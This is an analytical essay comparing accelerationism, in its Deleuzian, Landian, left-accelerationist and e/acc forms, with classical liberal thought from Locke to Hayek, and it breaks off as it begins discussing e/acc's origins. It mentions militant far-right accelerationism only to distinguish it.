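# Accelerationism and classical liberalism: what the movement takes from liberal thought and what it drops

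## What do "accelerationism" and "classical liberalism" mean?

Accelerationism is a family of doctrines whose supporters think people should intensify technological and capitalist change instead of restraining it. Classical liberalism is a much older tradition, running from John Locke in the seventeenth century to Friedrich Hayek in the twentieth. Classical liberals put individual liberty first and protect it through rights, general laws, limited government and free exchange. Many writers in both camps praise markets and distrust central planners, and some accelerationists cite liberals as authorities. However, the two camps came to favor markets in very different ways, and accelerationism began on the revolutionary left.

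### Where accelerationism came from

Accounts of accelerationism usually start with a passage in *Anti-Oedipus*, a 1972 book that the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari wrote in the aftermath of the student and worker revolt of May 1968. In it, they ask which path is the revolutionary one. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari consider the opposite course, going further "in the movement of the market". They think markets detach people and things from the customs that once fixed their place, a process they call deterritorialization. For example, land that a family held by custom becomes a plot that anyone with money can buy. They suggest that perhaps this process has not gone far enough, and that the thing to do is to "accelerate the process", a phrase they take from Friedrich Nietzsche.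 The passage consists mostly of questions and offers no programme.

The idea appealed because it reversed the usual socialist hope of regulating markets or replacing them with a plan. The two left-wing thinkers asked whether more market might bring about revolution. *A Marxist heresy?* (Cunningham, 2015), a review of the accelerationist literature, quotes a blunter version from their contemporary Jean-François Lyotard, who predicted that capitalism would perish "through excess" and never of bad conscience. Karl Marx had made a similar argument in an 1848 speech. He said that he voted for free trade because it was destructive: it broke up old nationalities, drove the conflict between workers and owners to its extreme, and so hastened the revolution. Liberals of the 1840s supported the same policy because they expected it to bring cheap bread and peace.

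A second wave came in Britain in the 1990s with the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a collective of staff and students at the University of Warwick. The philosopher Nick Land became its leading figure. Its members read Deleuze and Guattari alongside William Gibson's cyberpunk novels and listened to jungle, a fast style of electronic dance music. The political setting had changed since 1972, and Cunningham points out that free-market policy now seemed to have no rival. One critic called the result "Deleuzian Thatcherism". Mark Fisher, a former member, later described the group's outlook as a celebration of "the irrelevance of human agency". The CCRU still expected capitalism to lose control of the forces it released. Land dropped this expectation in his later writings, which describe no future beyond capitalism.

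The critic Benjamin Noys defined "accelerationism" in his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative* to criticise the French positions of the 1970s, according to *Accelerated Times?*, the University of Chichester's account of its professor's research. The word had already appeared in Roger Zelazny's 1967 science-fiction novel *Lord of Light*. *Nowhere Fast*, Xenogothic's blog history of the movement, credits the name to a circle of bloggers who were arguing about capitalism and culture in the late 2000s. Noys took part in blog debates before he published the book, so the two accounts overlap. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams adopted the label for themselves in a manifesto for the left, and Noys replied a year later with a second critical book, *Malign Velocities*.

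Land writes in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* that accelerationism is "old enough to have arrived in waves", and it now has three branches. Right-accelerationism, Land's version, supports capitalism as a process that drives itself and gives human wishes no special standing. Left-accelerationism, the version of Srnicek and Williams, seeks to repurpose capitalist technology to move beyond capitalism. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement started online in 2022 by Guillaume Verdon, under the pen name "Beff Jezos", and others. Its supporters want AI and energy use to grow as fast as possible.

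It is hard to find a description that all three would accept. The journalist Andy Beckett came close in a 2017 *Guardian* article, which Xenogothic quotes at length. He wrote that accelerationists want to speed up technology and capitalism, either because they think this is best for humanity or because they think there is no alternative. The first reason is a claim about human good, which a liberal can weigh against other claims, while the second leaves nothing to weigh because it denies that there is a choice.

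It is also unclear whether a movement still exists. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, written that November as the preface to a new edition of *Malign Velocities*, begins by asking why anyone should attack a dead movement. He observes that few people now claim the label and that what remains on the left is more sober. But he thinks reports of the movement's death are exaggerated, because debates over AI return to its old questions about whether machines will replace people and who controls the technology. Accelerationism has also reappeared, as e/acc, in "the upper levels of the corporate world", and he concludes that the right-wing strand is the one that has lasted. Noys's case that the movement has died depends partly on his treating accelerationism as a movement towards a postcapitalist future, which e/acc is not. On a wider definition, only one branch has died.

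### The violent doctrine of the same name

Noys also finds the word in use among far-right terrorists. Since the late 2010s, neo-Nazis and other white supremacists have used "accelerationism" for a strategy of murder and sabotage meant to bring society down and build white ethnostates in its place. The strategy is older than the label. The American neo-Nazi James Mason urged it in his newsletter *Siege* in the late twentieth century. The gunman who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 devoted a section of his manifesto to it. Many researchers call the strategy "militant accelerationism" to distinguish it from the movement this report covers.

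Accounts differ slightly on what the militants expect. Noys compares them with the far-right bombers of 1970s Italy, who hoped disorder would make people accept authoritarian rule. Xenogothic says they want to provoke the existing system into defending itself. Mason wrote of destroying the system outright, which fits the more common view that collapse is the aim.

It is uncertain how the militants came to use the word. Several analysts suspect that it came through Land, who in the 2010s took up neoreaction, an anti-democratic current whose online following overlapped with the alt-right. That would be a real and discreditable connection, but the doctrines still differ. Land, Srnicek and Williams, and the e/acc writers all want modern technology to go further and faster, while the militants attack power grids.

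### Six commitments of classical liberals

"Classical liberalism" is a label that people applied retrospectively to authors who disagreed about a good deal. Locke, for example, never called himself a liberal. According to the encyclopedia entry *Classical Liberalism*, the ideology got its name only in the early nineteenth century, well over a hundred years after it began to form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* traces the adjective "classical" to the period after the Second World War, when many who called themselves liberals favoured a larger economic role for the state, and those who opposed it began to call themselves "classical liberals" or "libertarians" to mark the difference.

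Those authors share a starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996) describes it as a presumption in favour of liberty: whoever wants to restrict a person has to give a reason, and the person does not need one to act. Liberty here usually means negative liberty, the absence of interference by other people. The twentieth-century philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave the example of a man who cannot jump more than ten feet into the air. The man lacks an ability, but he is no less free, because nobody is coercing him. On this view law can protect liberty, because without it the strong would interfere with everyone else. Six commitments make the presumption more specific.

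The best-known statement of individual rights is in Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke says that people living without a government are free but not in a "state of licence", because they can know by reason that no one ought to harm another "in his life, health, liberty, or possessions". He argues this partly on religious grounds, holding that people are equal and independent and are all the work of one maker. Many later liberals gave up the theology but still held that people have rights before there is a state, and that a state earns their obedience by protecting those rights.

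Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) is the main classical liberal text on free exchange. Smith argued that when two people trade by consent, each expects to gain, and that a merchant seeking only his own profit often does more for the public than he would by trying to serve it. He wanted individuals to be free to pursue their interests in their own way as long as they obeyed the laws of justice. The state would retain defence, the courts, and those public works that no private person could run at a profit. Smith also held that consumption is the whole purpose of production, which implies that the market should serve the people in it. Later liberals added a political argument. Hayek reasoned that if many people own printing presses and meeting halls, no government can silence its critics by closing its own to them.

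John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) sets out the harm principle, the rule that society may use power against a person's will only to prevent harm to others. It also defends open criticism. Mill argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes that he cannot be wrong. He added that even when the opinion is false, people who hold the true one need the challenge, because without it they forget their reasons and repeat the truth by rote. The argument applies to both popular and official doctrines, and it would apply to a doctrine of progress.

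Limiting and dividing power depends on institutions. Madison, in *Federalist 51* (1788), defends the separation of powers in the proposed American constitution. He thinks written boundaries between the branches of government will not hold by themselves, so each branch needs the legal means to resist the others, and its members need a personal motive to use them. Judges whose salaries depended on the legislature would be independent in name only. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he writes. The design relies on officials guarding their own powers jealously rather than on good rulers, and it works only while several of them have powers to guard.

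Constant's 1819 lecture, *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*, distinguishes two kinds of liberty. Citizens of ancient republics shared directly in sovereign power, voting on war and judging their magistrates, but they had almost no private independence. In Sparta, he says, the musician Terpander could not add a string to his lyre without offending the magistrates. Modern citizens have little influence on the state, and what they want from it is the right to answer only to the laws and never to someone's arbitrary will, to speak, to choose a trade, to use their property, to come and go without permission, to worship or pass the time as they like, and to have some influence on the government. Constant attributes much of the change to commerce, because people who can satisfy their wants by trading come to love their independence. Levy (2019), in *Two Hundred Years of the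 Liberty of the Moderns*, ranks the lecture among the most significant statements of liberal principles.

The demand that the law should bind rulers as well as subjects goes back at least to Magna Carta, and its fullest modern treatment is Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neoliberalism* (2021), Hayek thought of coercion as making one person's actions serve another person's will and purpose. A general law fits that description less well than an order does. A speed limit constrains every driver, including the transport minister, and all of them can plan around it. If an official decides case by case who may drive, nobody can plan, and everyone has a reason to please the official. Hayek feared large administrations for this reason, and said that their professional staff could become "the main rulers of the people". His objection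 applies to anyone's discretion, including that of officials who use it to help industry.

Toleration of different ways of life is the commitment that best shows what liberty is for. The Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt wrote his book on the limits of the state in 1791 and 1792, though only extracts appeared in his lifetime. *Of the Individual Man*, a selection from the book, defines the human goal as "the highest and most harmonious development of his powers". That development requires both freedom and "a variety of situations", since even a free person grows up stunted where everybody lives alike. An English translation came out in 1854, in time to influence Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* that people need room to try out different ways of living. Comparing political reforms with natural processes, Humboldt preferred the seed that falls unnoticed into the soil to the eruption of a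 volcano, which may be necessary but always destroys something. He was writing about revolutions, so it would be a stretch to call him an opponent of fast technical change.

### Libertarians, social liberals and neoliberals

Libertarians and classical liberals share much of their vocabulary, but libertarians set stricter limits on the state. They hold that it is unjust for anyone, including the state, to be the first to use force, which makes most state action look unjust. Robert Nozick, the philosopher who brought the position into academic debate in 1974, compared redistributive taxation to forced labour. Classical liberals also trust markets and distrust government but, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they will let the state provide public goods and even some tax-funded welfare. Hayek usually counts as a classical liberal for this sort of reason, and also because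 he argues from economics and law, while libertarians tend to argue from natural rights.

Social liberals, whom their contemporaries called "new liberals", broke away from classical liberalism around the start of the twentieth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they did so because markets had come to seem unstable, elected governments seemed fit to take on more tasks, and private property seemed to give some people unjust power over others. Many social liberals also wanted a fuller idea of freedom. The socialist R. H. Tawney defined freedom as the ability to act, so he would say that a woman who cannot afford a country club's fee is not free to join, even if no rule keeps her out. Hayek answered that freedom and wealth are both good but are different things. The dispute matters for accelerationism because a writer who promises to make people free by making them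 rich and powerful is using Tawney's idea of freedom, even if he rejects Tawney's politics.

"Neoliberalism" is often just a term of abuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves it for the views shared by three economists, Hayek, Milton Friedman and James Buchanan. They wanted strong liberal rights and capitalist markets, together with a constitutionally limited democracy and a modest welfare state. They were reviving classical liberal ideas to oppose communism, fascism and social democracy. Hayek can therefore be called both a classical liberal and a neoliberal, and for most purposes the two differ only in their period and their opponents.

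Classical liberals have never agreed on how far the state may go. They range from near-anarchists, to people who would tax only to pay for the protection of rights, to people who accept taxes for schools and roads. Hayek accepted a minimum income for those who could not earn one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most classical liberal economists of the nineteenth century supported the licensing of professions, health and fire regulations, and rules for banks. A classical liberal can therefore support a safety rule for AI, and opposing one is not enough to make an accelerationist a classical liberal. Whether either position is classically liberal depends on the reasons for it and on whether the rule is general or gives an official discretion.

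### How to compare them

For each of the six commitments, this report examines whether each accelerationist keeps it, changes its purpose, or drops it. Marx's vote for free trade is a clear case of a changed purpose. The free-traders supported the policy for the sake of the people who would trade and eat, while Marx supported it for the sake of the revolution he thought it would bring on. Such a difference hardly shows until a policy serves one purpose but not the other. A liberal who values markets for what they do for individuals has a reason to stop a profitable trade that rests on force or fraud, but someone who values markets only for producing growth or machine intelligence has to find that reason elsewhere.

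The purpose of open criticism can change in the same way. Mill valued it partly because it corrects errors, and an engineer who wants to improve a product quickly may value it for the same reason. But Mill also thought people need argument to understand their own beliefs and develop their minds. That reason would still hold if a machine could correct errors faster than any debate.

It is harder to show that a writer has dropped a liberal commitment. Some accelerationist texts reject one outright. Others are short manifestos that don't mention courts or constitutions, but this is weak evidence, since an American author may simply take such things for granted. It is more useful to look at what the author recommends when a right or a procedure would slow things down.

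Someone can accept some of the six without accepting the rest. Mill thought the cases for free trade and personal liberty were equally solid but rested on different grounds, and he left open whether personal liberty requires private property. A left-accelerationist could give up free exchange but keep open criticism and toleration, while a right-accelerationist could keep every market and reject Madison's checks on power.

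## How did Nick Land and his left-wing critics use liberal ideas?

Nick Land and his left-wing critics borrowed different things from liberals. Land took a theory of how markets work from the Austrian School, a line of economists that began in Vienna in the 1870s and includes Ludwig von Mises and Hayek. His critics Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams rejected that theory but kept the Enlightenment's aim of human emancipation. They also copied the way Hayek and his allies had organised to win the argument over economic policy.

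### Land's argument from feedback

Land's 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* rests on the idea of feedback from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Negative feedback keeps a system stable, as when a thermostat turns the heating off when a room gets too warm and on when it gets too cold. Positive feedback pushes a system further in the direction it is already going. If a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up its own sound, and the amplifier makes that sound louder and louder until it becomes a howl.

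Land describes capitalism as a positive feedback circuit in which commerce and industry "mutually excite each other". He gives no example, but the cotton trade could illustrate this. A merchant who finds buyers overseas gives mill owners a reason to install better machines. The machines lower the price of cloth, more people buy it, and the profits pay for the next machines. Land treats whatever holds this circuit back as negative feedback. On that view, a welfare state works like a thermostat, correcting the market whenever its results drift too far from what voters will accept.

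Land then argues that the circuit of commerce and industry has a direction of its own, unlike a thermostat, which serves whoever set the dial. He says the circuit needs less and less from outside as it tightens, and so becomes more autonomous. "It grows in order to grow", he writes, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". He calls the process nihilistic because it appeals to no value except its own growth, and he does not mean this as a criticism.

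In the 1990s Land had already described where he thought capitalism was heading. In "Meltdown", a 1994 essay that reads partly as science fiction and contains his most famous sentence, "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", markets learn to manufacture intelligence while governments try and fail to regain control. In "Machinic Desire", from the same period, he describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself out of its enemy's resources. The economic idea behind the imagery seems fairly ordinary. Competition rewards firms that calculate and produce better, and machines will eventually do both better than people, so competition will shift more and more of the economy to machines.

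The last part of Land's argument is that people have less time to make decisions than they usually assume. He thinks this time is shrinking because change keeps speeding up while thinking takes as long as it always did. He compares the situation to a hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion crushes the fusion fuel until it ignites. In the same way, he thinks, the collapse of society's ability to decide and the explosive growth of the modern economy are parts of one event. If a public debate about acceleration is now beginning, he suspects that it is "just in time to be too late". He therefore offers no policy for steering the process, and says that the point of analysing capitalism is "to do more of it".

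### What he took from the Austrian economists

In *Teleoplexy*, an essay in Urbanomic's anthology *#Accelerate*, Land defines acceleration as "the time-structure of capital accumulation" and traces it to Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, an Austrian economist who wrote about "roundabout" production in 1889. In Böhm-Bawerk's example, a farmer lives some way from a spring. He can walk there and drink from his hands whenever he is thirsty. He can also spend a day making a pail, or much longer hollowing out logs to pipe the water to his house. Both roundabout methods take time, and he has to live on savings while he works, but he ends up with more water for less effort. Böhm-Bawerk used "capital" to mean the goods people make along the way, such as the pail and the pipes.

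Land takes from this the idea that saving and building are parts of the same act. The farmer who puts off a drink to hollow out a log is making an economic decision and a technical improvement at once. So Land thinks technology and economics are only formally distinct, and he combines the two words into "techonomic". *Nick Land's Teleoplexia and Capital*, an article on the website Non.copyriot, explains Land's concept of acceleration as the steady diversion of resources from consumption to better methods of production and circulation.

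Böhm-Bawerk's farmer builds a pipe because he wants to drink. Land keeps the idea of indirect production but drops the consumption it was meant to serve. The Australian philosopher Vincent Lê (spelled "Le" in his earlier articles) tries to explain how this could happen in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*. He says competition forces producers to put most of their profits into better equipment rather than their own consumption, since a firm that spends its profits on its owners will fall behind a rival that reinvests. Improving the means of production then becomes an end in itself, which Lê calls a "means-ends reversal".

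That is a fair description of what a factory owner faces, but it's less convincing for a whole economy. The rival who reinvests gains an advantage only if somebody buys the product. Many buyers are other firms, but their orders depend on what someone further down the chain expects to sell to households. A defender of Land could answer that machines might one day trade with each other, so the final buyers need not always be human. But that would make the reversal a prediction about a future economy, whereas Land presents it as a description of the present one.

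Mises would have rejected the reversal. In *Human Action* (1949) he compared the market economy to a ship that entrepreneurs steer on the orders of its captain, the consumer. A manufacturer who ignores what people want to buy loses his capital to someone who pays attention. Land praises the book as "without parallel" and says that it makes Hayek's writings look "a little bit undergraduate". But as Lê points out to him, Mises "explicitly and repeatedly" denies that the market is an autonomous machine. Mises accepts that nobody designed the market's order, but he traces it to the conscious decisions of individuals. Land sides with Hayek on this point and admires his instinct for spontaneous order, although Hayek too thought of that order as serving the people in it.

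Land's debt to the Austrians causes him another difficulty. He tells Lê that he comes to the subject "from the liberal side". Smith and David Ricardo had explained the value of goods by the labour that went into them. Land thinks Marx worked this theory through so thoroughly that he exposed it as inconsistent, because nobody could derive actual prices from amounts of labour. The Austrians started again from the idea that a thing has economic value because somebody wants it, and Land says they were right. So he accepts that human wants are the source of all economic value, but he describes an economy that uses them as fuel. He could say that machines' wants will count in the same way, but he would need to explain what it means for a machine to want something.

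He also borrows "creative destruction" from Joseph Schumpeter, a student of Böhm-Bawerk's who stood apart from the Austrian School. Schumpeter used the phrase in 1942 to describe how new products and methods keep ruining old firms. Land says that creative destruction is "the whole of" capitalism, apart from whatever slows it down. Schumpeter also cared about what the process produced, and wrote that capitalism's achievement was to bring silk stockings, which queens had always been able to get, within the reach of factory girls. Someone who values creative destruction for making goods more affordable can ask whether a particular round of it was worth the damage. Land rules out that question because, on his account, there is nothing outside the process to measure it against.

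Scholars disagree about how liberal Land's ideas still are. Patrick Gamez, in *Posthumanism Meets Surveillance Capitalism* (2025), stresses their continuity with liberal thought. He traces Land's idea of capitalism as an artificial intelligence to Hayek's account of prices, in which the market gathers scattered knowledge that no single person has. Gamez also thinks that Land, in his later politics, merely catches up with radical right-wing libertarians such as Murray Rothbard and Hans-Hermann Hoppe, who wanted to break up the democratic state long before he did.

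Le (2018), in *The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science*, argues that everything Land has written since the late 1980s rests on the idea that philosophers distort reality by fitting it to human needs. Land began by attacking Immanuel Kant for saying that people can know things only as they appear to them. In the 1990s he came to see capitalism as the force that would break this limit. Le thinks Land changed Deleuze and Guattari's ideas in two ways. They had regarded human annihilation as a danger, but Land welcomed it. They had also noticed that capitalism rebuilds families and states even as it dissolves older customs, which Land ignored. Le adds that AI researchers such as I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge described runaway machine intelligence as a threat, while Land encourages people to accept it.

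The two readings are compatible, since Gamez mostly describes Land's conclusions and Le mostly describes his reasons. Le's reading matters more for the comparison with liberalism. Rothbard wanted free markets because he thought people own themselves and what they make, whereas Land, if Le is right, wants them because of what they will do to people. Le also sees a tension in Land's position, since Land started out despising everything all-too-human and now defends an economic system that runs on individual greed.

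### Can politics slow the circuit down?

Even if commerce and industry do feed each other, it does not follow that nobody can slow them. Land gives no equations, but a simple pair shows what he would need to prove. Suppose commerce *C* grows in proportion to industry *I*, and industry in proportion to commerce, while taxes, rules and customs take away a share *k* of each:

dC/dt = aI − kC

dI/dt = bC − kI

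Over time both grow at the rate √(ab) − k. If *a* and *b* are both 5 per cent a year and there is no brake, the economy grows by 5 per cent. With a brake of 2 per cent it grows by 3 per cent, and with a brake of 6 per cent it shrinks. All three cases have positive feedback, so whether the circuit runs away depends on how strong the brakes are. Finding that out requires studying history and institutions, not just cybernetics.

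Land's remarks on history suggest that the brakes on capitalism can be very strong. He tells Lê that the Chinese were "stupendously good at stopping capitalism happening" and that it took a century of foreign humiliation to change this. He thinks the present Chinese government may yet contain capitalism again. He says that capitalism got started in northern Italy because the city states could not agree with one another, so a military engineer whom one city turned away could sell his invention to the next. He also admits to a period of despair, common among neoreactionaries, when Western politics seemed to him to be destroying capitalism. These remarks are hard to reconcile with the claim in the 2017 essay that doing anything "would take too long".

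To resolve the problem, Lê suggests that people may be unable to leave the course capitalism sets, and that politics only decides how fast they move along it. Land agrees and compares the puzzle to Calvinism, in which God has settled the outcome but people must still act as though it were open. He concedes that the Calvinists never resolved this. Still, the compromise gives a liberal most of what she needs, because if a government can delay a change by several generations, the people living in that time have a real choice to make.

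The Italian example also supports Land on one point. A state that slows its own industry alone may fall behind its rivals, and every state knows this. Land describes capitalism as basically the exploitation of this failure to coordinate. His claim that politics comes too late is therefore more plausible for a world of competing governments than for any single government. This makes it an argument that treaties are difficult, which is a weaker claim than that political choice is impossible.

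Forces inside the economy may also slow it down. Sharzer (2018), in *Accelerationism and the Limits of Technological Determinism*, argues as a Marxist that technology does not drive capitalism by itself. Firms replace workers with machines to raise their profits, but on Marx's theory only human labour creates new value, so the average rate of profit eventually falls. Then firms lay off workers or move abroad, and recessions and wars destroy older factories and machinery. A liberal economist would reject this theory of value for the same reason Land does, but would agree that investment sometimes collapses, which a pure feedback account does not explain.

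Land also defends his view by definition, writing that whatever is able to keep feeding social acceleration "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". This protects him from every counterexample, because a planned economy that out-innovated the market would count as capital too. But the claim then can't help anyone judge whether planning or markets work better. In *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a polemic in the journal Triple Ampersand, the philosopher Reza Negarestani complains of positions made immune to reasons, and the complaint fits here. Mill thought people were entitled to trust a belief only while everyone was free to refute it. Land's claim fails that test even if nobody has censored his critics, because nothing could refute it.

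### The left-accelerationist manifesto

Srnicek and Williams published the *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013) on Critical Legal Thinking, a website for radical legal theory. They begin with climate breakdown, financial crisis and automation, and complain that the left has no plan for any of them. They blame this on what they call folk politics, a preference for local projects, street protest and leaderless assemblies. Srnicek and Williams say these make activists feel that they have done something but leave global finance unchanged.

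In "#Accelerate: Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics", Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek credit Land with seeing how dynamic capitalism is, but say that he "confuses speed with acceleration". In their view, capitalism moves fast but never changes direction, because every invention has to make a profit. They call this "a simple brain-dead onrush". Acceleration in their sense is "navigational", meaning that people discover new possibilities and choose where to go. They argue that the profit motive now holds technology back, as companies fight over patents and sell slightly improved versions of the same gadgets. They also note that the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would work three hours a day, whereas work has spread into evenings and weekends. The point about working hours has held up better than the one about gadgets, which has aged badly because private companies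 have since built AI systems that are much more than marginal improvements.

Srnicek and Williams conclude that the left should take over the technology that capitalism has built and use it for common ends. They say that any economy after capitalism will need planning, and that it is naive to expect people to create a new system spontaneously once the old one has gone. They think planners should use network analysis, large datasets and computer models. Srnicek and Williams do not say how much buying and selling would remain.

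Land replies that nobody can separate the technology from the market that produces it. In the 2017 essay he calls the distinction "wholly artificial". In an earlier blog post, reproduced on the site Neon Vagabond, he mocks left-accelerationists as a dissident faction within the braking mechanism who would like things to move faster. The historical evidence only partly supports him. Sharzer recalls Leon Trotsky's account of Tsarist Russia, which imported large modern factories into a peasant society under an autocrat. The machines worked there without the society that had invented them, but Trotsky also thought that factory labour prolonged the Tsar's rule. So people can move technology from one social system to another, as Srnicek and Williams hope, but its arrival does not make anybody free. Srnicek and Williams accept this in their manifesto, where they warn readers never to believe that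 technology will be enough to save them.

### Synthetic freedom

Srnicek and Williams dropped the word "accelerationism" from their next book, *Inventing the Future* (2015), and made more practical demands. They ask for full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income for everyone, and an end to the belief that people must earn their living by hard work. All these demands depend on an idea they call synthetic freedom.

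Srnicek and Williams argue that negative liberty is not enough, because a right is worth very little to a person who has no means of using it. Anyone may run for office in a democracy, but few people can afford a campaign. Anyone may turn down a bad job, but most people need the wages. Freedom, they argue, therefore has to include the means to act: the necessities of life, shared social resources, and technology that extends what people can do. They call this freedom "synthetic" because human beings have to construct it. Unlike Locke, who thought that people were free before there was any government, they think that people become freer as they build more.

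Tawney had made much the same case against negative liberty, and Hayek's answer to him, that freedom and wealth are different goods, applies here too. But Tawney wanted everyone to be able to do what comfortable people already did, while the two newer authors set no upper limit on what people should be able to do, because technology may give them abilities that nobody has yet had.

How far a classical liberal should object depends on the policy. A basic income interferes with taxpayers, but so did the minimum income that Hayek accepted. Milton Friedman proposed a similar policy, the negative income tax, in 1962. An equal payment to everyone also fits Hayek's idea of law better than much ordinary welfare does, because it is a general rule that needs no official to decide who deserves help and lets people spend the money as they like. But Hayek wanted a safety net for people who could not earn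 enough, while Srnicek and Williams want a payment large enough to let anyone refuse to work.

The definition of synthetic freedom is more troubling than the policy. Suppose a government forbids its engineers to emigrate and, by keeping them, doubles everybody's income. If freedom is the ability to act, one could argue that most people are now freer. A believer in negative liberty would say that they are richer, and that the government has made the engineers less free. Srnicek and Williams do not defend anything like this, and they treat freedom from interference as insufficient, not worthless. But they would need a separate commitment to individual rights to rule it out, because the concept of synthetic freedom does not.

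### A Mont Pelerin Society for the left

Hayek called the first meeting of the Mont Pelerin Society at a Swiss resort in 1947, when governments across Europe were nationalising industries and most economists believed in planning. A few dozen scholars attended. Over the next thirty years the society's members and their friends set up think tanks, cultivated journalists and worked out detailed policies. When inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s and the usual remedies failed, the members had alternatives ready.

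Srnicek and Williams want the left to copy the Mont Pelerin Society. The first practical goal in their manifesto is an intellectual infrastructure that can produce a new ideology, new economic models and the institutions to spread them. *Inventing the Future* tells the Society's history at length and concludes that a movement should prepare for decades before its chance comes. Srnicek and Williams acknowledge that this work needs money, and tell readers to seek it from governments, unions, think tanks and rich individuals.

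Fred Turner, a historian of digital culture who reviewed Srnicek and Williams's book, writes that imitating the New Right "makes a certain amount of sense" after so many failures on the left. In the German version of his review, Turner (2016) distinguishes copying neoliberal tactics from claiming that trade and technology will lead to utopia, and says that Srnicek and Williams want to do both. But the neoliberals also had wealthy business backers and an economic crisis that seemed to prove them right, so it is hard to know how much of their success came from good organisation. A left-wing group might organise for thirty years without a crisis that helps its cause.

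This method needed less change than anything else the left-accelerationists borrowed. Hayek's group was a private association that tried to persuade people, and anyone in a liberal society may found another to argue the opposite.

### Who would control the planners?

The manifesto's call for "maximal mastery over society and its environment" is its most alarming phrase to a liberal, because mastery over society means that some people control others. People disagree about what an economy should produce, and a planner who decides this for everyone also decides much about where they work and what they can buy. Hayek made this objection to socialist planning in the 1940s, alongside his better-known argument that planners cannot gather the knowledge they need.

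Several passages add to this worry. Srnicek and Williams say that the left must stop giving so much weight to "democracy-as-process", and that secrecy, hierarchy and exclusion "have their place". They approvingly quote Lenin's call for a state that keeps tens of millions of people to a single standard in production and distribution. They also want to bring the established media as close as possible to popular control, and Hayek's argument about printing presses applies to a popular authority as much as to any other.

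Williams and Srnicek say the authority they have in mind would be democratic. They reject "tyrannical totalitarian centralism" and say that centralisation would kill the left as surely as sectarianism. They want a "collectively controlled legitimate vertical authority" to work alongside looser networks, and many kinds of organisation instead of one party. They also distinguish their idea of mastery from that of the eighteenth century. In their view, planners cannot calculate the future exactly, so they can only estimate a range of likely outcomes, try something, and adjust when it goes wrong. Mark Fisher, who had by then moved from the CCRU to the socialist left, defended a similar view. In *Accelerate Management*, Fisher (2017) wrote that management is "precisely not synonymous with top-down control" and that democratic socialists have always promised a better managed society.

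Srnicek and Williams give the example of Project Cybersyn, a system that Salvador Allende's government built in Chile between 1971 and 1973 with the British management theorist Stafford Beer. Telex machines carried production figures from nationalised factories to a computer in Santiago. Beer wanted to protect the factories' independence, so he designed the system to warn a factory about a problem first and alert the officials above it only if the managers did not solve it in time. When truck owners went on strike against the government in October 1972, ministers used the telex network to keep supplies moving. The military coup of 1973 ended the project before anyone could test it on a larger scale.

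Beer's design shows that a planning system can leave decisions with the people closest to them, though the strike shows how useful the same system is to a government in a fight with some of its citizens. Ministers could have changed Beer's rule whenever they liked, so its survival depended on them. Madison would have asked who had both the legal power and the personal motive to stop them.

The manifesto does not answer that, and its definition of democracy makes an answer harder to find. Srnicek and Williams define democracy by its goal, "collective self-mastery", rather than by voting and discussion. But citizens use votes and open discussion to discover whether the collective is really in control. Without them, a planner who claims to act for everyone is difficult to contradict. Constant would have recognised the ideal as the liberty of the ancients, who had little private independence.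 Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that "self-mastery" is an especially easy ideal to abuse, because rulers can say they are doing what people would want if they understood themselves better.

The objection is much weaker against *Inventing the Future*. A parliament could introduce a basic income or a shorter working week by ordinary legislation, and a later parliament could repeal either.

### Which commitments each side keeps

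Land keeps free exchange, but for him its purpose is to increase itself rather than to serve people. He does not treat individual rights as moral claims. He tells Lê that a property right is something a superior power grants, and that the Austrians were naive to write as if they could set politics aside. This seriously challenges anyone who believes in natural rights, but liberals had an answer, which was to bind the superior power with a constitution. Land looks instead to Curtis Yarvin's proposal for states that companies own outright. He values a division of power between states, since competition among the Italian cities let capitalism escape, but shows no interest in dividing power within a state. Open criticism loses most of its role because, in his words, "the process is the critique," meaning that competition eliminates mistakes without anyone having to be persuaded. He does not value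 toleration for its own sake either, and thinks a way of life survives if it can compete.

Srnicek and Williams give up free exchange as the way to organise an economy. They keep open criticism within their own movement and welcome tactics they disagree with, but their plan for the media could endanger open criticism outside the movement. They like having many organisations but don't explain how one could legally stop another, and they say nothing about general laws that would bind the planners. They come closest to classical liberals on toleration. A worker with a basic income could leave a job she hates and try another way of living, which would add to Humboldt's "variety of situations". The agreement is limited, though, because in their manifesto they look forward to humans who have moved beyond the earth and "our immediate bodily forms", while Humboldt was writing about powers that people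 already had.

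## What do effective accelerationists claim, and does their argument from physics hold?

Guillaume Verdon, who co-founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), says physics supports speeding up technology. E/acc writers also argue that regulators know little and that concentrated power is dangerous, which sounds much more like Hayek or Madison. They usually present the two arguments together, but neither depends on the other. The argument from physics fails, while parts of the second argument are strong.

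### How e/acc began

Verdon is a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2023, he says he opened an anonymous Twitter account to try out ideas he felt unable to discuss under his own name. As "Beff Jezos", a play on the name of Amazon's founder, he joined late-night audio chats, sometimes with only five or ten people. There he met another anonymous user, bayeslord.

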